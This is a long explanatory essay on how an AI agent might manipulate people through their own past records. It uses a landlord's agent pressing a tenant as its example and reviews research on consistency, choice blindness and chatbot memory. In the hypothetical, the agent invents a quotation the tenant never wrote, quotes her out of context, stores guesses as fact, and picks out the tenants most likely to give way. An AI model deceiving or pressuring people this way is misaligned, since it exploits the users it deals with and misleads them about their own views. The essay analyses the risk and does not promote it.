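Suppose a woman puts up a small road-safety sign. Nobody forced her to, so she concludes that she must care about road safety, as a neighbour who saw the sign might. The psychologist Daryl Bem called this self-perception. It doesn't require her to feel any discomfort, because she is working out what she thinks from what she has done.

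Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that two conflicting thoughts produce an unpleasant state, similar to hunger or thirst, which people try to relieve by changing an attitude or a behaviour. Aronson argued that the theory makes its clearest predictions when the conflict concerns a person's view of herself. For example, a swimmer who thinks of herself as honest and has just told people on campus to take short showers would be uncomfortable remembering that her own are long.

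People also want to look consistent to others. A customer who has shaken hands on a car may go through with the purchase because he doesn't want the salesperson to think him unreliable, whatever he thinks of himself. Burger and Caputo consider three explanations of the low-ball, including commitment and self-presentation, and think all three probably contribute.

Some of these explanations give more reason than others to expect a consistency trap to work in a private chat. If people mainly want to look consistent, the trap may work poorly when the only audience is software, unless the target expects the landlord to read the transcript. If people mainly learn about themselves from their own conduct, an audience hardly matters, but the conduct has to be informative. A tenant who paid the rent only to avoid moving out wouldn't learn much from that about her opinion of rents.

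### Changing the conduct or changing the mind

The swimmer who remembers her long showers can take a shorter one, or she can decide that the drought is exaggerated, which would remove the conflict without making her less comfortable. Hypocrisy experiments try to bring people's conduct closer to a standard, whereas people who justify themselves bring their beliefs closer to what they have already done.

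The researchers had good reason to expect the first change from the swimmers, because all 80 women had just said they favoured saving water, half had put their names to the cause, and the next shower was a minute away. In Festinger and James Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), by contrast, the students couldn't change what they had done. They spent an hour on tedious tasks, and the researchers then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Asked afterwards for their own opinion, on a scale from −5 to +5, the students paid $1 gave an average of 1.35, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and −0.45 for students who hadn't told the lie. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was reason enough to lie but $1 wasn't, so the students paid $1 eased their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said. Bem's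 explanation didn't depend on discomfort. Anyone watching a man praise a task for a dollar would suppose he liked it, and the man may suppose the same about himself.

Dana's agent tries to change her conduct by citing her post about honouring agreements, and her opinion of rent increases by citing her payment. The evidence that opinions can be changed this way has recently become much less secure.

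In induced-compliance experiments, which follow the 1959 study, people write an essay arguing against their own view. Some are told they are free to refuse, and others are just assigned the essay. Dissonance theory predicts that those who felt free will move further towards the essay's position, because they can't tell themselves they had no choice. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) led a large test of that prediction across many laboratories, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. A later plan for reanalysing the data, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, draws on 3,822 participants in 18 countries. In the replication, attitudes after the essay didn't differ significantly between people given more choice and people given less. The result held when the researchers changed which participants they excluded and how they measured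 attitudes, and they concluded that the method may not provide robust evidence for dissonance.

They did find that people who wrote against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote about something neutral. So writing the essay seems to change opinions, but apparently not because people are free to refuse. They may be persuaded by the arguments they have just written, or they may guess what the researchers hope to see.

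Sleegers (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, describes the project as a constructive replication, which keeps the logic of the original experiments without copying any one of them in every detail. It tested one procedure, in which nobody put up a sign, agreed to a price that then rose, or recalled a wasted shower, so the findings about those have to be judged on their own evidence. The replication does weaken the standard explanation, because the inventors of induced hypocrisy took their account of why it works from the earlier essay and speech experiments.

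Another limitation of applying the essay result to consistency traps is that the participants wrote the arguments themselves. The target of a consistency trap reads the agent's case against her, and is presumably thinking of a reply.

### How large the effects are

The most useful recent figures come from *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), which reports two meta-analyses, each averaging the results of many studies. One covers 217 results, from 31,242 participants, in experiments in which people first did, recalled or imagined something good. The other covers 132 results, from 14,443 participants, in experiments in which people started with something bad.

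In foot-in-the-door requests for good causes, agreeing to a small favour raised compliance with a larger one by 0.44 standard deviations on average. If 30% of people would agree to the larger request on its own, that corresponds to roughly 49% agreeing after a smaller one. The effect is slightly larger than is typical in social psychology.

The studies behind the average are mostly small, though, with a median of 74 participants. All 58 unpublished results in the pool came from other kinds of experiment, so the average leaves out any unpublished foot-in-the-door failures. Ferguson and colleagues looked for statistical signs of missing results and found none, but with only 37 foot-in-the-door results, those tests could easily miss a gap. Older meta-analyses, which included requests with no moral side, such as taking part in market research, found smaller effects (correlations of about 0.15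 to 0.17). In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), Arthur Beaman and colleagues reported that nearly half of the studies had found no effect or an effect in the wrong direction.

The low-ball technique had an average odds ratio of about 2.5 in Burger and Caputo's meta-analysis, which would raise agreement from 30% to about 51%. It worked most reliably when people made the first agreement publicly, the same person made both requests, and the terms got only modestly worse.

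Neither technique involves telling people about their past. Among the experiments on good deeds, 45 results came from participants who only recalled one, and the average effect on what they did next was about zero, so bringing up a good deed doesn't dependably produce another. Effects differed between types of deed, such as recalled and performed ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for other differences between the studies. Individual experiments also disagree. Rotella and Barclay (2020), whose work the meta-analysis discusses, found that people who recalled a good deed gave more to charity than people who recalled something neutral. In another experiment, with 5,091 participants, recalling moral behaviour raised people's intentions to help others, whether the behaviour was recent or long ago.

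Good deeds can also have the opposite effect, which psychologists call moral licensing, where someone who has been generous feels entitled to be less so. Ferguson and colleagues found an average licensing effect of 0.25 standard deviations when the later behaviour was bad, such as cheating, but it fell to around zero after one correction for missing studies. The effect in a well-known licensing experiment had also shrunk, from 0.87 standard deviations in the original to 0.15 in a large multi-site replication. The first estimates of the older commitment effects may have been too high as well.

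The findings about bad behaviour cast doubt on how well it works to argue "you have done this before, so you can't refuse now". Across the 132 results, Ferguson and colleagues found no conditions in which doing or recalling something bad reliably led to more of it. People were somewhat more likely to do something good afterwards, by 0.27 standard deviations, as if to make up for it. An accusation about the past might therefore work through guilt when the demand looks like a way to make amends. For example, telling a man that he forgot his sister's birthday could help sell him an expensive present. It would probably be harder to get him to cut corners by pointing out that he has done so before.

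Hypocrisy experiments ask people to do something close to making amends. Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019), in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies and found that the method increased intentions and behaviour. They couldn't tell whether it made people uncomfortable, as dissonance theory predicts, because too few studies had measured discomfort.

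Priolo and colleagues also found that reminding people of their lapses could be enough, without first having them argue for the standard. If so, a persuader would only need to cite a person's record. But when researchers compared 16 studies that emphasized the standard with 19 that gave it little emphasis, they found a moderate effect in the first set and a weak or non-significant one in the second. The safest reading is that lapses bother people more when they have just said, in their own words, why the rule matters. Having someone else quote their old post back to them may not have the same effect.

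### What changes when an opponent does the reminding

Most of these experiments differ from a consistency trap in ways that should make it less effective, though nobody has measured by how much.

Ferguson and colleagues included only experiments in which the first act and the later opportunity came in the same session, because whatever people do in between could affect the result. Their averages therefore describe effects within an hour or so and don't cover a payment made last year. The lawn-sign effect lasted two weeks. Dickerson and colleagues cite work by Michael Pallak and others in which householders who had publicly committed to saving energy used less of it for six months or more. But the researchers were measuring whether those householders did what they had promised, not how they responded to a new demand.

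Most participants also agreed to the first step freely, whereas Dana's payment was hardly a free choice. Both self-perception and dissonance theory predict that acts done under pressure will influence later behavior less, because people can attribute them to the pressure. That would be reassuring, but a similar prediction failed in the multilab replication, so we can't rely on it much.

Who makes the request seems to matter for the low-ball and less for the lawn sign, where a stranger made the second request. In Ferguson and colleagues' pooled experiments on good deeds, the average effect was about the same whether the second act had a separate audience or the same one as the first. Only 28 results had separate audiences, and few of them resembled a negotiation. A letting agent's software combines the two cases, because it may have had no earlier contact with the tenant but represents the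 landlord who took her money.

The biggest difference is probably that the researcher by the swimming pool never called anyone a hypocrite or said that a hypocrite must now hand something over. She asked friendly questions and thanked people for their help. Stone told Medical Xpress (2008) that the aim was to get people to persuade themselves, not to humiliate them, and that the key was to remind them of the hypocrisy privately. In *The Hypocrisy Trap* (2025), excerpted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Michael Hallsworth likewise recommends gently showing people where their conduct departs from what they say. He contrasts this with public accusations of hypocrisy, which he thinks have got out of control.

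People who feel pressured sometimes resist. The psychologist Jack Brehm used "reactance" to mean the urge to recover a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Dickerson and colleagues describe an example from an earlier study of campus showers, by Aronson and O'Leary (1983), in which prominent signs told people to take shorter showers. Some people used less water, but others sabotaged the signs and took extraordinarily long showers.

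The wording of the signs was bossy, but it didn't accuse anyone in particular. Carrie Fried's recycling experiment, *Hypocrisy and Identification With Transgressions* (1998), came closer to an accusation. Some participants could see that their past lapses were linked to their names, while others' lapses stayed anonymous. The anonymous participants did more to support recycling, as hypocrisy researchers expect. Those identified with their lapses tended to lower their opinion of recycling instead.

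Someone who wants people to recycle would count that as a failure, but a persuader that wanted to change the belief might not. Suppose a company wants a customer to stop objecting to its waste and can show that she throws away bottles herself. If she responds by caring less about recycling, the company has its concession. But a landlord who wants a tenant to live up to her post about agreements would gain nothing if the tenant decided that agreements matter less than she had thought.

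The Perth experiment is the main evidence that an outsider's reminder needn't backfire. Households cut their electricity use after being told that it conflicted with what they had said. But they had little reason to suspect the messenger, who gained nothing obvious from the cut. A tenant reading a message from her landlord's agent knows that the landlord stands to gain, and she can reply more easily than a household could to a letter about its electricity.

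### People who don't mind being inconsistent

Some people care much less about consistency than others. In *Preference for Consistency* (1995), Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom introduced a questionnaire to measure how much people want their actions and beliefs to be consistent, and how much they want others to see them as consistent. They then repeated several standard consistency experiments, including a foot-in-the-door request, and found the predicted effects mainly in people with high scores.

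In a follow-up, *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (2001), Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues reminded people of a favour they had already done, then asked for another. The reminder made those who valued consistency more likely to agree and the others less likely, perhaps because the others felt they had done their share.

This might help to explain why recalled good deeds have an average effect of about zero. If a reminder wins over some people and puts off others, the two effects can cancel out. A persuader that sent every tenant the same reminder would get that average. One that could work out from a tenant's messages how much she hates to contradict herself could do better by reminding only the tenants it was likely to win over.

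## People who defend choices they never made: false records of one's own past

So far the landlord's agent has cited things Dana really did and wrote. Suppose it now tells her that she called a 9% increase fair in March, though she never did. She might deny it at once, but she has sent hundreds of messages since then, and the agent has the file open while she doesn't. She could easily decide she must have said something like it.

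Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have spent two decades running experiments that give people false reports of their own choices. They call it choice blindness when someone fails to notice that the reported choice is not the one they made, and then defends it.

### The wrong photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. With three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

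Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting everyone who mentioned a suspicion afterwards raised the total to 26% at most. People with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike.

People explained choices they hadn't made with as much detail, confidence and emotion as their real ones. Some praised a feature found only in the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the person who praised a solemn-looking woman's smile. The original choice therefore sometimes still influenced their explanations.

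*This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) recounts that the vast majority of people who heard the procedure described were confident they would have noticed the deception.

### Arguing for the opposite opinion

A preference between two strangers' faces matters little to anyone, so the Lund group next studied moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether the state should be free to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

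The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper over some of the statements on the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed. The experimenter asked each participant to read three answers aloud, two of them reversed. For each answer, the experimenter checked what the rating meant ("so you do agree that...?") and asked for an explanation.

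Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, usually saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. Three raters then judged the transcripts without knowing the original answers. By their agreed judgments, 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

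During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, the group tested whether this could affect a vote. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), 160 voters said which coalition they favoured and rated 12 policies on which left and right disagreed, such as raising the petrol tax. While 113 of them were writing, the experimenter filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side, then secretly stuck it over the original. The second sheet changed an average of nearly seven answers per person.

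Participants corrected 22% of the changed answers they discussed, and often gave knowledgeable, coherent arguments for the rest. The experimenter then laid a coloured template over the sheet, and together they counted how many answers fell on each side. In 92% of cases the total put the participant in the opposing camp, and all of these participants accepted the total as their own.

When asked again how they would vote, the participants whose answers the experimenter had altered moved an average of 16 points towards the false total on a 100-point scale. The 47 people in the control group, whose answers were left alone, moved less than two points. The headline figure of 48% willing to consider changing sides includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. 10% switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided.

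This is closer to a consistency trap than the photographs are, because participants went from single answers to an overall position and then to a decision. Nobody called them hypocrites or told them to change their vote. About half of those who held firm said they had always belonged to their side or voted for it, in effect weighing their own longer record against the sheet of paper.

### What was left after a week

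The election experiment couldn't show whether the changes would last, because the researchers explained the trick straight afterwards. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before telling anyone. They ran the same experiment twice, with 140 people and then 232, most of them in their early twenties.

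Participants used a tablet to rate 12 policy proposals from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read out and confirmed each answer, while the others also gave their reasons. Participants could press a button to change an answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

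When people accepted a false answer, their opinions moved towards it. A few minutes later, the shift was about 20 points for those who had only confirmed the answer and about 30 points for those who had also given reasons for it. After a week with no further prompting, the shifts were still about 10 and 20 points, respectively.

These figures describe only the people who were fooled, and they had been less sure of their answers to begin with. Because the tablet altered answers at random, a fairer measure compares all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with all the unaltered ones. The effect after a week was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second by that measure.

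People who had to explain their answers corrected slightly more of the altered ones than people who only had to confirm them. Across all the altered answers, they didn't end up significantly further from their original views than those who only confirmed. Explaining an answer may help some people spot the error and push those who miss it further towards the false view.

Even a correction didn't always undo the effect. In the second experiment, among people asked for reasons, those who spent longer on a false answer before correcting it moved further towards it. Strandberg and colleagues noticed that these participants often started to justify the false answer before correcting it. If Dana first responds to the invented message by explaining what she must have meant, she may already have moved a little towards the agent's version.

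### Why a false record can act as evidence

People may infer their attitudes partly from their past choices, as Bem proposed in his theory of self-perception. A form that you completed ten minutes ago is normally excellent evidence of what you think. If your memory conflicts with the form, a position between the two is reasonable. Strandberg and colleagues note that the shifts a few minutes later were about as large as you would expect if people gave the form and their memory equal weight, and they don't regard the participants as irrational.

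A target who accepts a false record is mistaken about what she did, and may come to hold the view it attributes to her without feeling any pressure. In an ordinary consistency trap, she knows what she did and feels pressure because she dislikes contradicting it. Participants also differed from the essay writers in induced-compliance experiments, who knew they were arguing against their own opinion.

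The cause of Johansson and colleagues' result isn't settled, and they drew no conclusion about it. One possibility is that people who invent reasons for a view find those reasons convincing.

False feedback can also damage the memory that someone would need to challenge it. Strandberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment from their group in which false feedback about people's choices distorted how they later remembered them.

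### Who notices, and whom they blame

Participants notice more reversals when they are more confident in their original answers. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people's average confidence was 77 out of 100 for the answers they later corrected and 58 for those they didn't. People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning also corrected more, but interest in politics made no difference. Even when people in the park had placed their answers at the very end of the scale, they missed almost a third of the reversals.

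Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the Swedish election study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Trained magicians questioned 56 people in Buenos Aires, who noticed 40% of the altered answers they discussed. The 3,106 people who finished an online version noticed 45%. Government supporters were quicker to spot changes to their answers on social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition supporters were quicker to spot changes on corruption.

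Choice blindness itself replicated, but its effect on voting did not. In Buenos Aires, nobody who had named a preferred candidate switched. Some said they felt too strongly about the other party, and others said the questions had missed what mattered to them. This seriously weakens the case that false records can win concessions, because a persuader gains little from a target who accepts the record and still refuses. The evidence on how long the effects last is also mixed. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which false feedback changed people's preferences between faces, but the change was gone a week later.

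People may accept a false record more readily when it flatters them. A later experiment by the Lund group, *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), made people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump look more moderate than they were, and 94% of the 136 participants accepted the result as their own. The researchers suspect that the outcome might have been different if they had called people "wishy-washy" instead of suggesting that they were open-minded. A charge of hypocrisy is less welcome than either description, so people may be less willing to accept a false record that supports one.

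Some people who don't object to an altered answer have probably noticed something. Online participants in Argentina who accepted an altered answer were less confident in it (74 out of 100) than in comparable answers they had really given (80). In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues also found signs of hidden detection in people's pupil size.

Participants may keep quiet partly because they trust the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested this by staging a computer crash halfway through a version of the photograph experiment. An actor came in to fix it, behaving as either an expert or an incompetent. On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent actor noticed, compared with 11% of those who had met the expert. By the last swap, the figures were 30%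 and 15%, a difference that could have been due to chance. In two further experiments, the researchers planted doubts beforehand through gossip in the waiting room or a clumsy welcome message, which helped people notice the first swap but not the later ones.

Explicit warnings have helped less. Marchant and colleagues report that when Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018, *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*) told eyewitnesses that errors might occur, detection didn't rise significantly, though it may have come sooner. Interviewing people about how they made their choice looks promising. In another study Marchant and colleagues cite, 80% of people detected the swap after such an interview, compared with 33% without one.

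In all these experiments the source of the false feedback seemed honest, if sometimes inept, and people who noticed a mistake usually blamed themselves. Dana has more reason to be suspicious, because her landlord's agent wants another £108 a month from her, so she should be harder to fool than someone helping a researcher in a park. But she would have to remember a message from March, while the Lund participants only had to remember answers they had given minutes earlier.

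### Three ways an AI system could get the record wrong

The false message about a 9% increase is an invented record. A language model can produce a plausible, dated quotation that matches nothing in the file. Choice-blindness experiments come closest to testing this error. Dana can check the quotation by asking to see the original, but only if she doubts it enough to ask.

A true record quoted out of context is harder to catch than a false one. Suppose Dana did write in March that 9% would be fair if the landlord replaced the lift, and the agent quotes only that 9% would be fair. When she searches her messages, she will find those words, and recognising them may make her trust the quotation more. She needs to read the rest of the sentence, or the message she was replying to. Al Gore's critics would have had to do the same with his interview about smoking.

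The remaining error is a guess stored as fact, like the note "tenant accepts increases" that a program might write after one payment. Dana never wrote a sentence she could check it against. Unlike an invented quotation, the guess might be right, and it might strike her as a fair description of someone who dislikes arguments. How often chatbots save such notes is a separate question from how people respond to them.

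The Argentine researchers came close to testing that response. At the end of the online version, they told participants that a complex algorithm had found their opinions closer to those of the candidate they didn't support. The researchers used terms such as "machine learning" to make this sound scientific, but the result they reported didn't depend on participants' answers. About 5% of those whose answers had been altered then changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But people a few days from a bitterly contested election probably already knew whom they supported, whereas a tenant may have no settled view of rent increases for a false note to contradict.

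Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used AI-written text but no AI persuader. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one. One time in five, they saw the rejected reply on the next page, labelled as their selection, and were asked to justify it. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant rejected a reply that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate". The swaps were probably easy to miss because the replies were unfamiliar and nothing depended on the choice.

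A short search found no experiment in which an AI system gave people a false account of their own past views. Such an experiment would also have to let the system ask people for something, because no participant in these studies stood to lose money by accepting the false record.

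## What ChatGPT stores about its users

Measuring how often a real chatbot saves guesses such as "tenant accepts increases" requires reading its notes, which are stored in private accounts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, nearly all of them in Europe or the United States. The users requested their data under EU data-protection law, which lets people demand a copy of what a company holds about them.

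The files contained 2,050 of these notes, or memory entries. They came from 65 of the 80 people, an average of about 32 each. The researchers traced every entry to the message that triggered it, so they could compare what ChatGPT recorded with what the person typed.

### Notes that nobody asked for

For 84 entries, or 4%, the user had told ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without any such request. The researchers found the requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store". The researchers may have missed a few, because the search terms they list are English and 30 of the 65 people mostly used other languages.

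Dash and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the entries. It found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of them, most often names and details of people's economic or social identity. In 7% it found data that the law protects more strictly, usually about health, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. The 28% figure is rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 entries themselves, the model's labels matched theirs only 74% of the time on average. The legal definition also covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so a lawyer might count nearly every entry in a named account as personal data.

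GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the entries, and here its labels matched the researchers' much better. Nearly three quarters of these entries recorded a desire, broadly defined to include preferences and goals. One noted that a user had "a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life". A company selling a £900 coaching course could use that note to set a consistency trap, by arguing that he would sign up if he meant it.

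Beliefs would be more useful to a persuader, who needs a principle the user holds in order to force a concession. But they appeared in only about 6% of all entries, and not all of them are principles. The paper's example of a belief is that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice, having little money and no quick access to a doctor. That would help a persuader choose a target, but it doesn't commit the user to any principle.

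### Where the notes go wrong

The paper's main accuracy figure is that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what users had said. This figure is actually the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the text the researchers compared it with. That text included ChatGPT's own earlier notes about the same person, so a note that repeated an old mistake would score well. On average, an entry shared only 47% of its words with the message that triggered it. Counting words can also miss a reversal of meaning, since every word of "Dana accepts rent increases" appears in "Dana never accepts rent increases".

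GPT-4o's ratings of whether each entry followed from the conversation are a better guide. It rated 77% of entries as something the user had said or a fair paraphrase of it, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. One person asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet, which is a reasonable inference. Another wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o rated that entry as weakly supported. He probably does like Nirvana, but he might have been making a playlist for a friend.

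At these rates, someone with 32 notes would have about three with weak support or none. Some of those would be correct anyway, because GPT-4o couldn't see files users had uploaded. It marked one user's name as unsupported, although ChatGPT had presumably read it in an attached file.

In the Nirvana note, ChatGPT infers a lasting attitude from a single act, as the agent did with Dana's payment, though a wrong guess about music does much less harm than one about rent.

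### Rewording the question

Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, to keep ChatGPT from saving sensitive notes about users. They gave smaller language models examples of messages and the notes ChatGPT had made from them, so that the models could predict what ChatGPT would save from a new message. If the predicted note is sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests a wording that reveals less. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

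In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged nearly all the reworded versions more private than the originals, and the researchers thought about nine in ten still got a useful answer. But they didn't check what ChatGPT would have saved from the new wording. The user who asked about Nirvana hadn't said anything about himself either, yet the chatbot took his request for similar bands as a sign of his taste. It could likewise take a request for tips on quitting as a sign of a habit. Rewording is also of limited use when the answer depends on personal facts, as it would if Dana wanted help answering her landlord.

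### From saved notes to a running summary

The donated entries were an older kind that ChatGPT saved one at a time. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company post from June 2026, says that such notes tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has also drawn on past chats. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a version that uses a background process, which the company calls dreaming, to combine many conversations into one body of memory and keep revising it. In OpenAI's example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went.

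This should remove many outdated notes, though it could add a false one if the trip fell through and the user never mentioned it. Someone in Dana's position would also find it harder to point to the message that the software had misread, because a summary of dozens of chats is less close to anything she wrote than a single note is.

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, delete memories, turn memory off, or open a temporary chat that doesn't create memories. ChatGPT may also list the chats, files or emails that contributed to a reply, so a user whose own words were quoted back to them could check the original context.

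According to the same page, the summary leaves things out, and the list of sources may not show everything that shaped a reply. The "Don't mention this again" option doesn't delete the chat or email the memory came from. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a saved memory made from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to find and delete both.

### An audit of five chatbots

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested memory and its controls in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal details unusual enough that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess them. In June and July 2026, they worked these details into ordinary conversations on free accounts, without asking the chatbots to remember anything.

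They then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, and looked for the details by reading whatever memory page the product offered and by asking the chatbot what it remembered, first in general and then detail by detail. Finally, they deleted the saved memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again. In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of the 83 details, and the last two are the shares of detail-by-detail questions that the chatbot answered correctly.

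| Chatbot | Details found in memory by any method | Details on the memory page | Correct answers before deleting memory | Correct answers after deleting memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | None | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | None | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

A user who reads the memory page will therefore miss a lot. Averaged over the five products, the page showed about half as many details as the researchers got by asking for them one at a time. Asking isn't reliable either. In one exchange, Copilot denied knowing the user's date of birth, then gave it when the prompt was reworded. Dana's assistant could tell her it has no note about rent increases and still use one to shape its answers.

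The deletion results look bad for ChatGPT and Copilot. After deletion, ChatGPT still produced facts it could hardly have guessed, such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa. But OpenAI says deletions can take time to spread through its systems, with a limit of 30 days for some of them, so the audit may have tested ChatGPT before the deletions were complete. The results also varied with how the researchers had supplied the details. Copilot's share of correct answers after deletion was 24% with one method and 2% with another.

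That different way was to paste in text, such as an email or a set of notes, that contained phrases like "remember this", and then ask for help with it. Copilot kept 65% of the details this way and Claude 47%, well above their figures in the table. So words that a user has only copied can end up in the record. Jarin and colleagues only pasted text about the account holder, so they didn't test whether a chatbot would store somebody else's claim as the user's own view. That would matter to Dana if she pasted in her landlord's message, including the claim that she had already accepted the increase, and asked how to answer it.

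The audit counted only details that came back correct, so it adds nothing to Dash and colleagues' estimate of how often memories are wrong. It also covered only two people, both invented.

### Agents that read the inbox

Chatbots mostly rely on what people tell them, whereas personal agents can look things up themselves. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026, at first only for people paying at least $100 a month on a personal account. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened them on 2 December to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. With the user's permission, a Dot can search an inbox, log in to websites with saved passwords and, in the United States, make purchases that the user approves one by one. It can also use ChatGPT's memory.

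OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot finding that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and preparing a refund request. To do that, it needs a record of what the user bought, when, where and for how much. Records of what someone did are harder to dispute than a chatbot's note about their tastes, but these don't show why the user bought the television.

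OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) says the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, but only those on paid plans can use Dots. According to Keverenge, Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free where it is available, and can watch eBay listings and flag emails the user may have missed.

### Whose side the records are on

These records are on Dana's side of the negotiation, and her landlord's agent can't open her ChatGPT account. They could become part of a trap only if the company that runs her assistant used them against her, or if they reached someone else who wanted to.

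Studies by Dash and colleagues and by Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT stores information that could be used to press users into concessions, that it gathers most of this information without being asked, and that some of it is wrong. Neither study found a company using memory this way. They weren't looking for it, so that isn't much reassurance, but nothing in their data supports the fear that companies do this.

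There is better evidence that users' information can be shared outside ChatGPT. Other companies can offer apps inside ChatGPT, and Tech Brew (2026) reports that these apps can receive "relevant context" from a user's conversations, as well as the user's ChatGPT memories. A company might have a good reason to learn through its shopping app that someone is vegetarian, but a seller could use the same access to learn that a customer has been promising herself a holiday for two years.

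An assistant can also reveal personal details by accident. Jarin and colleagues tested Gemini, the only product in the audit that would send emails by itself, with prompts designed to make it leak. Gemini put 59 of the 83 details into emails to an outside recipient at least once, though none of them had come up in the current conversation. The leaked details included a home address, the names of relatives and a history of heavy drinking.

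Suppose Dana asks a Dot to look for a cheaper flat and tells it she could stretch to £1,310 if she had to. If that figure slipped into an email about her current tenancy, her landlord's agent could quote it to her as proof that £1,308 is acceptable. Keverenge reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. The audit doesn't show how well Dots would keep such a figure private, because the researchers finished collecting data two months before Dots came out.

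## Software that searches a person's history for what will move them

A persuader can do little with someone's records if it can't tell which of them matter. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) describes two people who both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. The offer of a better tent might win over the first person, but the second needs to hear that somebody else will organise the trip.

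A persuader that knew both people's histories could make each of them a fair offer, or it could search those histories for something to hold against them. Two research systems from 2026 show how software can do the searching, though neither sets consistency traps. One predicts whether an argument will change someone's mind, and the other sells car insurance to invented customers.

### Predicting who will change their mind

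ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Deltas are useful to researchers because each one is a person's own statement that a particular argument worked. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's earlier writing on Reddit helps predict which comments will earn a delta. Their data cover 1,676 opinion posts by 1,326 people, each with at least 15 earlier posts or comments. The researchers call their code ReCAP.

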